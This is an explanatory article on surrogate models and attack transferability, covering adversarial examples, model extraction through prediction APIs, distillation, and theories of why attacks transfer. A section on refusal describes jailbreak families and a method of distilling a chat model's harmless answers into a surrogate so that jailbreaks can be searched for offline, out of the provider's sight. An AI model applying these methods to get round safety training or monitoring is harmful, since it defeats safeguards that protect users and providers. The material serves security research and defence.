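# Surrogate models trained on a target's harmless answers, and how far attacks made on them transfer

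## What is a surrogate model, and why would an attacker need one?

A surrogate model is a machine-learning model that an attacker fully controls and uses in place of another model, the target, whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. The attacker looks for weaknesses in the surrogate, which is easy to inspect, and then tries to exploit the same weaknesses in the target. Researchers also call the surrogate a substitute, a source or a proxy, or a student if it has learned from the target's answers. An attack *transfers* when it works on the target even though the attacker developed or tested it only on the surrogate.

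The method is older than chatbots. Researchers developed it on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, and the basic ideas are easiest to see there.

### Adversarial examples, and the access they take

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, which left the picture looking the same. The label given by GoogLeNet, an image classifier, changed from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, according to a radiology overview, *Convolutional neural networks*, that reprints the images.

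Random noise of that size would usually have done nothing. This noise worked because the researchers had calculated it. A classifier's training relies on a cost function J, which measures how wrong the output is, and anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that training has set) can work out the gradient of J: for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it makes the output more wrong. The altered image is then

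x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the weights and ε the size of the step. Every pixel moves by a hair in the harmful direction, and there are a great many pixels. In a purely linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn, so a step too small to see can still have a large effect if n is large.

Computing gradients requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them has white-box access, while one who sees only the model's outputs has black-box access. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box access more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data as well, and uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights. It considers black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces open to any user. Companies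 that sell access to a closed chat model offer the public only black-box access.

An attacker without gradients can query the target repeatedly during the search, changing the input, checking the output and keeping the changes that help. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from them. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still search along the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent techniques against classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but each one goes to the target, where the provider can count it, refuse it or charge for it.

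The other option is to search for an attack on a surrogate and then use it on the target. The attacker owns the surrogate, so they have gradients again and can search for as long as their computers can run. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, strictly define a transfer attack as one in which the attacker sends the target no queries while making the attack. Under that definition, the surrogate need never have had contact with the target. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, conclude that hiding a model's weights and restricting queries to it does not protect it effectively, since anyone who can train a model on compatible data has a surrogate.

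A surrogate trained on the target's own answers combines the two options. The attacker first queries the target to collect training data, then uses the surrogate to search for an attack, and returns to the target only when there is something to try on it.

### Refusal and jailbreaks

An attacker usually wants a chat model to give an answer it was trained to refuse, rather than a wrong label. A chat model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The software picks a token, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on enormous amounts of text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. This later stage includes safety training, in which developers fine-tune the model on examples of acceptable answers, adjust it towards answers that score well on some measure of preference, or do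 both. The aim is for the model to refuse requests for dangerous help in a sentence or two.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) list the common families in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in role-play, some translate it into a language that is rare in training data, and some disguise its spelling or encoding. Others append a string of characters found by automated search. This last family is most like the panda picture, since the search often uses gradients and therefore needs white-box access to some model, though not necessarily the one under attack.

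The comparison with images is limited. Text is made of separate tokens, so a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can, and a jailbreak doesn't need to be invisible. It is also harder to tell whether a jailbreak has worked. It's easy to check whether a classifier labelled a picture "panda", but a chat model can fail to refuse and still give a useless answer. This makes a jailbreak success rate hard to interpret without knowing who or what judged the answers. In experiments by Angell and colleagues, weaker automatic judges counted useless answers as successful jailbreaks, which made transfer look more common than it was.

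### How much a model's answers reveal

Training one model to reproduce the outputs of another is called distillation. Its original purpose was to transfer what a large, slow model had learned to a small one that takes less computation to run (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*). The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. In an attack, the attacker uses the target as the teacher, usually without its owner's consent.

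Hinton and colleagues noticed how much information sits in a teacher's wrong answers. A good classifier that sees a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but that probability is still many times larger than the one it gives "carrot". The single label "BMW" throws this away. A student that trains on the full set of probabilities, which they call soft targets, receives it with every example. To make the tiny numbers count, they compute the probabilities at a raised "temperature" T:

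qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the raw score for class i. A larger T flattens the distribution, so that the differences among unlikely classes weigh more in training.

Soft targets can help a lot. In a speech-recognition test, a model trained on ordinary labels for 3% of the data classified 44.5% of short slices of sound correctly. The same model trained on soft targets for the same 3% reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% it achieved with ordinary labels for all the data. The teacher that supplied the soft targets had learned from the full set. A second experiment bears more directly on harmless answers. The researchers removed every 3 from the handwritten digits used to train a student on its teacher's outputs. After they corrected one number, which set how readily the student called anything a 3, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the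 small probabilities the teacher gave that certain 2s or 8s were 3s. So a student can learn about a category it has never been shown, at least when it sees the teacher's full probabilities.

An attacker may not see a model's confidence scores. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied how much harder this makes copying a model. They copied their own models through the paid interfaces of online services. Take logistic regression, a simple two-way classifier with d inputs. Its confidence score is p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x+β)), which rearranges to ln(p/(1−p)) = w·x + β. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns w and β, and d + 1 queries are generally enough to solve for the whole model. On Amazon's service, they made an exact equivalent of a digit-recognition model with 650 queries in 70 seconds. When the service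 returns only the top label, a query shows which side of the boundary a point lies on but not how far away it is. Tramèr and colleagues could still build copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs, but for some model types they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

A chat interface may return only text, hiding the token probabilities and the representations, which are the vectors of internal activations that the model computes along the way. Each token is a bit like a top label, except that chat software commonly draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the token that appears may not have been the likeliest. But an answer of a few paragraphs contains hundreds of tokens, each chosen in light of everything before it, so it provides much more information than one label per question. To distill a model from text, an attacker fine-tunes the student on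 question-and-answer pairs so that it gives higher probability to the tokens the teacher produced. The hundredfold increase in queries that Tramèr and colleagues measured comes from much simpler models and can't be used to estimate how many queries this would take, but it suggests that hiding the probabilities slows copying without preventing it.

### The idea under study

Angell and colleagues tested an attack that combines these ideas. The attacker asks the target a large number of harmless questions and fine-tunes a surrogate on the answers, starting from a chat model whose weights are public. The attacker then searches for jailbreaks on the surrogate, with full white-box access, and sends only the finished ones to the target. Until then, the target has received no harmful requests, and the surrogate has been trained on no examples of how the target responds to them. Angell and colleagues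 report that the fine-tuning helped the attack in experiments that used openly available models as both target and surrogate. This result was far from obvious in advance, because answers about recipes and grammar contain no refusals to imitate and don't appear to show where refusal breaks down.

The questions used to train a surrogate look like ordinary use to the provider of a closed model. A benign prompt is one that no safety rule gives any reason to refuse, so the model answers it, and an external safeguard (a filter or classifier that checks inputs or outputs outside the model's own weights) has no harmful content to catch. An attacker who instead searches by querying the target directly leaves a trail of failed attempts at something forbidden, which a provider can look for. Angell and colleagues kept harmful instructions away from the teacher to mimic an attacker who would rather not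 keep sending them to a proprietary model.

That is a reasonable guess about how attackers behave, but it doesn't show that providers would notice nothing, because the experiments included no provider and no monitoring. A provider might notice tens of thousands of harmless questions from one account, although plenty of legitimate customers send as many. The attacker also has to send the finished jailbreak to the target eventually, and a filter could catch it then.

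### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says the method "works" might mean that training makes the surrogate more like the target, that attacks made on the surrogate then transfer better than they did before, or that those attacks transfer well enough to matter. These claims need different evidence, and a person could accept any one of them while doubting the next.

Researchers can measure how similar two models are without attacking either, by counting how often they give the same answer or checking whether their internal representations place the same prompts close together. Greater similarity may not always mean better transfer, however. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) found that the boundaries different classifiers draw between categories lie close together, whichever direction one moves in from an input, but it also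 gave cases where attacks do not transfer.

Miller and Vosoughi found that an image classifier can be a better surrogate when its training is stopped early, even though it is then worse at classifying images. They made attacks on classifiers at various points in training and tried them on other, fully trained classifiers. In one typical pairing, attacks made on the half-trained surrogate cut the target's accuracy to 5.6%, while attacks made on the fully trained one left it at 26.6%. The advantage was smaller with a larger and harder set of images, and for one of the surrogates it more or less disappeared. None of these surrogates had learned from a target's answers, so the result is not direct evidence against distillation, but it does undermine the assumption that the better-trained surrogate must be the better one to attack from.

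To test whether distillation makes attacks transfer better, the researcher applies the same attack method to the surrogate before and after distillation and compares how often the resulting attacks succeed on the target. A rise from 2% to 4% would count as better transfer, and could accurately be called a doubling, even though 96% of the attacks would still fail.

How often attacks transfer from one model to another varies widely. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013), the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, reports error rates from 2% to 87.1% when examples made for one model were tried on others. Whether a given rate is high enough for an attacker also depends on the number of attempts they can make and the target's defenses. An attacker who can try many times needs only one success, so a low rate may be enough. A high rate measured on a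 bare model in a laboratory may be of little use against a commercial service that also filters inputs and outputs.

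## How were surrogates trained from a target's answers before chat models?

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers trained surrogates on the answers of image classifiers, text classifiers and translation services. Each team had to decide which inputs the attacker should send. The target will answer almost anything, but queries cost money and may attract attention, so the attacker wants inputs whose answers are very useful for training the surrogate. The first experiments used variations on examples from the target's own task. Later ones used unrelated photographs, and then strings of random words.

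These historical results come from targets that were small by current standards and had no safety training to get around. The methods have stayed in use longer than the models. For example, *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses Knockoff Nets, a method from 2019, as a standard way to copy a classifier.

### A hundred digits and their variations

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who sees only the target's top label for each input and has almost no data. The attacker knows roughly what the target does, such as reading handwritten digits, but nothing about how it works.

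An attacker with a large labelled dataset could train a surrogate without labels from the target. Without such a dataset, the attacker needs inputs for the target to label. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise, but their surrogates failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs a digit classifier normally receives.

Their own procedure has five steps. The attacker collects a very small set of plausible inputs, say ten pictures of each digit, and chooses a type of neural network suited to images. They send the pictures to the target and record its labels, then train the surrogate on the results. In the fifth step they use this rough surrogate to decide what to ask next. For each picture, they work out which small change to the pixels would most affect the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave, and add the changed picture to the set:

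S₍ρ₊₁₎ = S₍ρ₎ ∪ { x + λ · sign(J(x)[O(x)]) : x ∈ S₍ρ₎ }.

S₍ρ₎ is the set of pictures after ρ rounds, O(x) is the target's label for picture x, and λ is the step size. J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each of the surrogate's outputs responds to each pixel, and the square brackets mark the row for the target's label. The attacker then goes back to the third step with the larger set. The new pictures are used as training examples rather than attacks. They lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the target's labels for them help locate the boundaries between its categories.

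The set doubles every round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. Ten rounds would take 102,400 queries. Papernot and colleagues cut this to 3,600 by varying only a limited number of randomly chosen pictures in the later rounds.

The researchers tested the attack on MetaMind, Amazon and Google services that automatically trained a classifier on a customer's data. They uploaded a standard collection of digits and attacked the resulting models without seeing inside them. MetaMind's model classified 94.97% of digits correctly. A surrogate that started from 150 digits in the standard collection classified 81.20% correctly, and one that started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad classified only 67.00% correctly. MetaMind's model still misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made on the first surrogate and 78.72% of those made on the second. Attacks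 made on a logistic-regression surrogate trained with 800 queries succeeded 96.19% of the time against Amazon's model and 88.94% of the time against Google's.

These rates need some qualification. The Amazon and Google models already misread about 8% of unaltered digits. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, which is easy to attack and happened to be the same type of model as the surrogate. The alterations were also large. Each pixel moved by three tenths of the distance from black to white, which leaves a digit readable but is visible, unlike the change to the panda. In a trial on a target that the researchers ran themselves, the share of attacks that transferred fell from 85.22% when each pixel moved by half the distance from black to white to 22.35% when it moved by a quarter.

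Papernot and colleagues concluded that a surrogate's accuracy was not strongly connected to how well its attacks transferred. In an experiment with traffic signs, attacks made on a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as those made on more accurate surrogates, or better. Their digit experiments suggest a closer connection. Among nine surrogates with different designs, the three least accurate had the three lowest transfer rates, and the most accurate had the highest. (The most accurate one shared the target's design, which may have raised both its accuracy and its transfer rate.) It seems that a surrogate can be poor at the task and still be useful to an attacker, though accuracy isn't irrelevant.

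An approximate surrogate also takes far fewer queries than an exact copy. Tramèr and colleagues needed 108,200 label queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small neural network. Papernot and colleagues used 2,000 queries to train surrogates with more than 100,000 parameters, but with no guarantee that these matched the target.

A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), found that a neural-network surrogate gave the same label as a neural-network target on 78.01% of test digits. This rose to 89.28% when the attacker periodically reversed the direction of the step. Neural-network surrogates never matched more than 62.75% of the labels of a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no thresholds. A support vector machine, which separates categories with flat boundaries, matched only 11.98% of a neural network's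 labels, little better than guessing among ten digits.

### Photographs of the wrong things

Papernot's attacker still needs a few examples of the target's task. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) removed that requirement. Its attacker sends the target ordinary photographs from public collections, without knowing what the target's categories mean. Unlike Papernot's, this attacker wants a free replacement for a paid service, so the surrogate has to do the target's task well.

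The targets classified everyday objects, 200 species of bird, indoor scenes and the severity of diabetic eye disease. One source of queries was a set of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. According to the 2018 version of *Knockoff Nets*, those categories included 42% of the everyday objects, but only 1% of the bird species and none of the grades of eye disease.

A bird classifier that receives a photograph of a lorry still returns a probability for each of its 200 species, and the surrogate trains on those probabilities. Hinton and colleagues' student model learned to recognise a 3 in much the same way, from the small probabilities that its teacher assigned to other digits. Orekondy and colleagues also tried choosing the photographs adaptively, favouring kinds of picture for which the target's answers were confident, varied and still different from the surrogate's.

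Orekondy and colleagues report that unrelated photographs were enough to train a surrogate that performed well, and they made what they call a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for about $30. Their method needs thousands of queries, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), whereas later methods that generate artificial images need millions.

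*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli and colleagues, 2019) describes two advantages the attacker had in these experiments. The target returned its full list of probabilities, and the surrogate began as a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. That network could already tell shapes and textures apart, so the target's answers only had to teach it how to sort them. A survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), adds that the surrogate could differ in design from the target and still perform well, provided that both had started from pretrained networks.

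*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) repeats the Knockoff Nets experiments and compares surrogates trained on the target's answers with surrogates trained on the correct labels. The target's answers helped little more than the correct labels did, so the target was mainly useful for saving the attacker the work of labelling. This matters less to an attacker who wants adversarial examples, because they are interested in the target's mistakes, which correct labels don't contain. But in the original experiments, Orekondy and colleagues judged their surrogates by accuracy on the target's task, so their results don't show whether attacks on those surrogates would have transferred.

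### Random words

Papernot's method changes an input slightly in an informative direction. This works with pixels, but a word can't change slightly, so text needed another approach. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) tried an equivalent for text with little success, then tried sending the target random words.

Krishna and colleagues' targets used BERT, a language model that Google had released publicly. BERT turns a text into representations, and a developer adapts it to a task by adding a small final layer and fine-tuning the whole model. Krishna and colleagues assumed that the attacker would also start from BERT. They sent the targets either nonsense made of words from Wikipedia's vocabulary or real sentences and paragraphs from Wikipedia. When a task involved two texts, they used a simple rule to connect them. For example,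 they made a "question" about a paragraph by taking random words from it, putting a question word in front and adding a question mark at the end.

The table shows each model's score on real test examples, with the surrogate's agreement with the target in brackets. The last row uses F1, which measures how much the words in two answers overlap and has a maximum of 100.

| Task | Queries | Target | Surrogate trained on nonsense | Surrogate trained on Wikipedia text |
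|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% (92.8%) | 91.4% (94.9%) |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% (80.4%) | 77.8% (82.2%) |
| Where in a paragraph is the answer to a question? | 87,599 | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 (78.1 F1) | 86.1 F1 (86.6 F1) |

Krishna and colleagues estimated that the queries for these attacks would cost between $62 and $388. On a fourth task, answering yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, training on nonsense failed altogether. Hiding the probabilities did little to protect the targets, since the Wikipedia-trained surrogates lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when the attacker received only the top label.

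Nonsense worked here, which is surprising because Papernot's surrogates had learned nothing from noise. The surrogate's starting point seems to explain much of the difference. Krishna and colleagues repeated the question-answering attack with QANet, a network that had no general language training beyond a ready-made set of word vectors. It scored 79.5 F1 after training on the target's answers to real questions, but only 55.9 after training on its answers to nonsense. The BERT surrogate scored 79.1 on the same sort of nonsense because it had already learned a good deal about English. XLNet, a stronger language model than BERT, made an even better surrogate, although the target was a BERT model. Krishna and colleagues concluded that the power of the starting model matters more for a surrogate's accuracy than its resemblance to the target.

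The surrogates matched their targets much less closely on inputs that weren't real questions. On new queries of the kind each had trained on, the nonsense-trained surrogate agreed with its target at only 50.5 F1 and the Wikipedia-trained one at 59.2. This is partly because answers to nonsense are somewhat arbitrary. Krishna and colleagues trained five target models on identical data, changing only the random starting point, and these agreed with one another at 90.4 F1 on real test questions but at 41.2 on nonsense. The nonsense questions on which the five did agree made better training material than the rest, which suggests that the surrogate was mainly learning what it could have learned from any competent model of the task. That is useful to an attacker who wants a working copy, but less so to one looking for weaknesses peculiar to a single model, especially since adversarial examples are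 often strange inputs.

Krishna and colleagues mention adversarial examples as a possible use of their surrogates, but their experiments test copying. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) tests that use by copying BERT-based sentiment and topic classifiers and then trying attacks made on the copies against the originals.

### Errors in translation

The early experiment most similar to an attack on a chat model involved translation, because a translation service returns a whole sentence of generated text. Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, took English sentences from sources such as Wikipedia, had a commercial service translate them, and trained an imitation model on the pairs. They then used the imitation model to search for small changes to a sentence that would produce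 a wrong translation, and tried the changed sentences on the real service.

Some of the errors transferred to public translation services. Google's translator correctly translated into German a plea for rescue that gave the temperature as over 100°F. When the researchers changed the figure to 102°F, the German gave it as over 22°C, a mild temperature. The attack still worked in April 2020. The imitation model used to find this error had been trained on ordinary sentences, not ones chosen to confuse a translator.

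A single example can't show how often this happens, and mistranslating a number doesn't involve a refusal. Wallace and colleagues measured transfer rates when they tested a defense in which the provider returns altered translations to mislead the imitation model's training. The defense lowered both the imitation model's translation quality and how often attacks transferred. This is consistent with the idea that attacks found on a closer imitation transfer more often, although the altered training data could have lowered the two separately.

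### Being right and agreeing with the target

These experiments use two standards for a good surrogate, which Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call accuracy and fidelity in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Accuracy is how often the surrogate gives the correct answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. Accuracy matters to a thief who wants a free replacement for the target, while fidelity matters to an attacker who wants to study the target's weaknesses.

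Suppose a target answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly. Surrogate A answers all 100 correctly. Its accuracy is 100%, but its fidelity is 90% because it disagrees with the target on the ten questions the target gets wrong. Surrogate B repeats all ten of the target's mistakes and makes four new ones. Its accuracy is only 86%, which makes it a worse product than A, but its fidelity is 96%.

The accuracies of the target and the surrogate limit fidelity. If the target is right on a fraction a of inputs and the surrogate on a fraction b, they can agree on at most 1 − |a − b| of them. A surrogate that is more accurate than its target must therefore disagree with it on some inputs, and a surrogate that corrects the target's mistakes doesn't help someone who wants to exploit them.

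Krishna's results on classifying sentences as positive or negative allow a rough estimate of how many of the target's mistakes a surrogate inherits. The target was wrong on 6.9% of test sentences, the Wikipedia-trained surrogate was wrong on 8.6%, and the two disagreed on 5.1%. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. If both are wrong on w% of sentences, then 6.9 + 8.6 − 2w = 5.1, so w is 5.2. The surrogate therefore repeated about three quarters of the target's mistakes. Some of those sentences are presumably hard for any model, so training on the target's answers doesn't explain all of the overlap.

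Transfer depends almost by definition on the surrogate's fidelity to the target on the attacks themselves. An attacker selects an input because the surrogate gets it wrong. If there are only two possible answers, the attack transfers exactly when the target gives the same wrong answer. With more answers, the target may also make a different error, which counts as a success unless the attacker wanted a particular one. Agreement on ordinary inputs may be a poor guide to agreement on attacks. The surrogate trained from trackpad digits was so much less accurate than MetaMind's model that the two can have agreed on at most about 72% of ordinary digits, yet 78.72% of the attacks made on it transferred. Papernot and colleagues attributed this to similar gradients, meaning that pixel changes that harmed one model tended to harm the other.

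It is hard to train a surrogate to very high fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a model's final weights depend partly on chance, including tiny variations in how graphics processors do arithmetic, so an attacker can't expect to train an identical model. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) reports a study in which fidelity peaked at 93.4%, even though the attacker had all the training data and knew the training settings. Jagielski and colleagues also recovered a network's weights directly from its answers, without training a surrogate, and the recovered network agreed with the target on every test input and every transferred adversarial example. They left extending this method to larger networks as an open problem.

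### A guarantee for classifiers

*Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov et al., 2024) offers a mathematical guarantee rather than a measured success rate. The attacker repeatedly distills the target classifier into a surrogate, adding training examples each round. The paper proves that if the surrogate can learn well enough from the target's answers, the attacker will find an adversarial example for the target after a finite number of rounds.

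A simplified argument shows why such a guarantee is possible. Suppose the attacker can always find a point within a distance R of some input that the current surrogate misclassifies. They try this point on the target. If the attack fails, they add the point to the training set with the target's correct label and retrain the surrogate. A surrogate that fits all its training examples will now classify that point correctly. If its output can't change too abruptly, it will also be right about everything within some distance r of the point. Each new attack must therefore be at least r away from every earlier failure, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit within distance R of the input. The failures must eventually stop, which means that an attack has worked on the target.

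This simplified argument shows that success must come eventually, but it gives no reason to expect it soon. For inputs with n pixels, the argument allows up to (1 + 2R/r)ⁿ failures. A digit picture has 784 pixels, so even if r is as large as R, the limit is 3⁷⁸⁴, a number with 375 digits.

For a language model, this kind of guarantee would mean almost nothing. The number of prompts of any given length is finite, so trying them all would also find a jailbreak, if one exists, in a finite number of attempts. The assumptions also fit chat models badly. A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list, but a chat model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and someone has to judge whether the answer counts as a success. A surrogate fine-tuned on a sample of those answers won't reproduce all of them exactly.

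The simplified argument also requires the attacker to send every failed attack to the target and correct the surrogate by training it on the reply. An attacker who asks only harmless questions during training never makes those corrections, so the surrogate could match the target's harmless answers perfectly and still differ from it on jailbreaks.

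## What makes an attack on one model work on another?

It isn't obvious why two models trained on different pictures would make the same mistakes. Papernot and colleagues thought that attacks made on their inaccurate digit surrogates transferred because the surrogates' gradients resembled the target's. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues worked out how much that resemblance should matter.

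### The angle between two gradients

Let ℓ be the target's loss (its cost function) on an input x. Write g for the gradient of that loss and ĝ for the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same input. If the attacker changes the input by a small amount δ, the target's loss changes almost in a straight line:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · g.

With full access, the attacker would move along g. Without it, they move a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient instead, so δ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖, where ‖ĝ‖ is the length of ĝ. Putting this into the first formula gives

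rise in the target's loss ≈ ε (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the surrogate's gradient has cancelled out, and only its direction matters.

Suppose an input has two numbers, the target's gradient is (4, 3), and ε is 0.1. The gradient has length 5, so an attacker with full access can raise the target's loss by 0.1 × 5 = 0.50. A surrogate with gradient (3, 4) gives the direction (0.6, 0.8) and so the step (0.06, 0.08), which raises the target's loss by 4 × 0.06 + 3 × 0.08 = 0.48, or 96% of the rise with full access. A surrogate with gradient (4, −3) matches the target on the first number but has the wrong sign on the second. Its step is (0.08, −0.06), which raises the loss by only 0.32 − 0.18 = 0.14. A gradient at right angles to the target's, such as (3, −4), would not raise the loss.

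The panda attack used only the signs of the gradient's components. The gradients (4, 3) and (3, 4) have the same signs, so the better surrogate works as well as the target itself for that kind of attack.

### Sensitive targets and smooth surrogates

The formula also contains ‖g‖, the length of the target's gradient, which doesn't depend on the surrogate. If the target's gradient were (0.4, 0.3), an attack made on the same well-aligned surrogate would raise the target's loss by 0.048 instead of 0.48. A transfer rate therefore partly measures how fragile the target is. Developers can shorten a model's gradients with regularization, a training penalty that keeps the model simple. Demontis and colleagues found that, among targets of the same type, the more strongly regularized ones were harder to attack. Comparing gradient lengths doesn't work across types, because one of their logistic classifiers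 had the longest gradients but wasn't the easiest to fool.

Real attacks usually take many steps, climbing until the surrogate's loss stops rising, so the smoothness of that loss matters. If the loss is jagged, the climb may end on a small peak that exists only because of the particular examples the surrogate was trained on. A surrogate trained on a fresh sample of the same kind of data would have its peaks elsewhere, and the target probably would too. To measure this effect, Demontis and colleagues retrained surrogates on ten different samples and calculated how much the loss at a given point varied.

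The researchers tested these ideas on pictures of 8s and 9s. The target and the surrogate each trained on 5,900 pictures, with none in common. The surrogate used the correct labels, so the attacker never queried the target. They tried simple and complex versions of linear classifiers, neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). The simpler versions made better surrogates on average, and their losses varied less from one training sample to another. Transferred attacks also came closer to matching attacks made with full access to the target when the surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the target's. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well.

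Calculating the cosine takes the target's gradient, which an attacker can't get from a closed model, so they can only choose a surrogate that seems likely to have a high cosine. The formula is also reliable only for small steps. It implies that an attack made on a surrogate can never beat one made on the target directly, but Demontis and colleagues found cases where it did when they tested attacks that tamper with a model's training data. They think this happens because an attacker who follows the gradient of a smooth surrogate can reach a high point of the target's loss that they would have missed by following the target's own, more jagged loss.

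### Useful patterns that break easily

Similar gradients would explain why an attack on one model works on another, and training on similar data may explain why the gradients are similar. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that models trained on similar data learn the same useful but fragile patterns.

A feature here means any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry a picture looks. With two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. Suppose furriness has an average agreement of 0.6 and an attacker can lower it by at most 0.1. It keeps at least 0.5, so it is robust. A faint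 texture might have an average agreement of 0.2 that the attacker can lower by 0.5. The texture helps classify ordinary pictures, but under attack its average agreement falls to −0.3, so it tends to point to the wrong category.

Ordinary training teaches a classifier to use any feature that improves its accuracy, so it uses the texture as well as the fur. If the texture really is common in pictures of cats, a second classifier trained on other cat pictures will probably learn to use it too, and an attack that changes the texture will then fool both.

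The main evidence comes from training classifiers on deliberately mislabelled pictures. Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered ordinary pictures so that a standard classifier mislabelled them, then kept the wrong labels for training. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained new classifiers on these pictures and tested them on normal pictures with normal labels. If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the original classifier, the new classifiers should have learned nothing useful.

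When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, the new classifiers correctly labelled 63.3% of normal test pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 95.3%, and guessing would score 10%. In a harder version, each category had one fixed wrong label, so every dog might be labelled a cat. A classifier that relied on visible shapes would learn to call dogs cats and fail on normal pictures. The new classifiers still scored 43.7%, so they must have learned something from the alterations that was also true of real cats.

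The version with random labels may be flawed, because the alterations might slightly change the visible features too. Gabriel Goh, whose work Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that a classifier could gain a small amount of accuracy from such changes. This doesn't explain the results of the harder version, in which visible features mislead the classifier.

To connect the alterations with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the harder dataset, which they had made with a network called ResNet-50. The types that learned more from it were also fooled more often by ordinary attacks on ResNet-50. Five is a small number, though, and some types may resemble ResNet-50 in other ways. A finding by Preetum Nakkiran, which they also cite, supports the link. He constructed adversarial examples designed not to transfer, and classifiers could not learn the task from them. It seems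 that some adversarial examples are quirks of one model, and that the ones that transfer tend to use patterns in the data.

People may be able to perceive some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most of the images.

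### Several surrogates at once

If transfer depends on what models have in common, an attacker should do better by searching for an attack that fools several surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested this with three ResNets of different sizes, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet photographs. They used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly.

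How well attacks transferred depended heavily on what counted as success. When any wrong label would do, between 61% and 95% of attacks made on one network fooled another. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, at most 4% did. (Researchers call this second kind a targeted attack, which is a confusing name, since every transfer attack has a target model.)

For the ensemble attack, the researchers averaged the probabilities from four networks, searched for an image that raised the average for the label they wanted, and tried it on the fifth. The fifth network now gave the chosen label for 38% to 46% of the images if it was a ResNet, 24% if it was VGG-16 and 11% if it was GoogLeNet. The attack may have worked best on the ResNets because each of them had two close relatives among the four surrogates. The ensemble attacks also changed the images more, by about 30 brightness levels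 out of 255 instead of 23, but Liu and colleagues report that larger changes had not helped attacks made on a single network.

They also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data they knew nothing about. By the researchers' own judgement, Clarifai returned something close to the chosen label for 18% of the images made on the ensemble and 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone.

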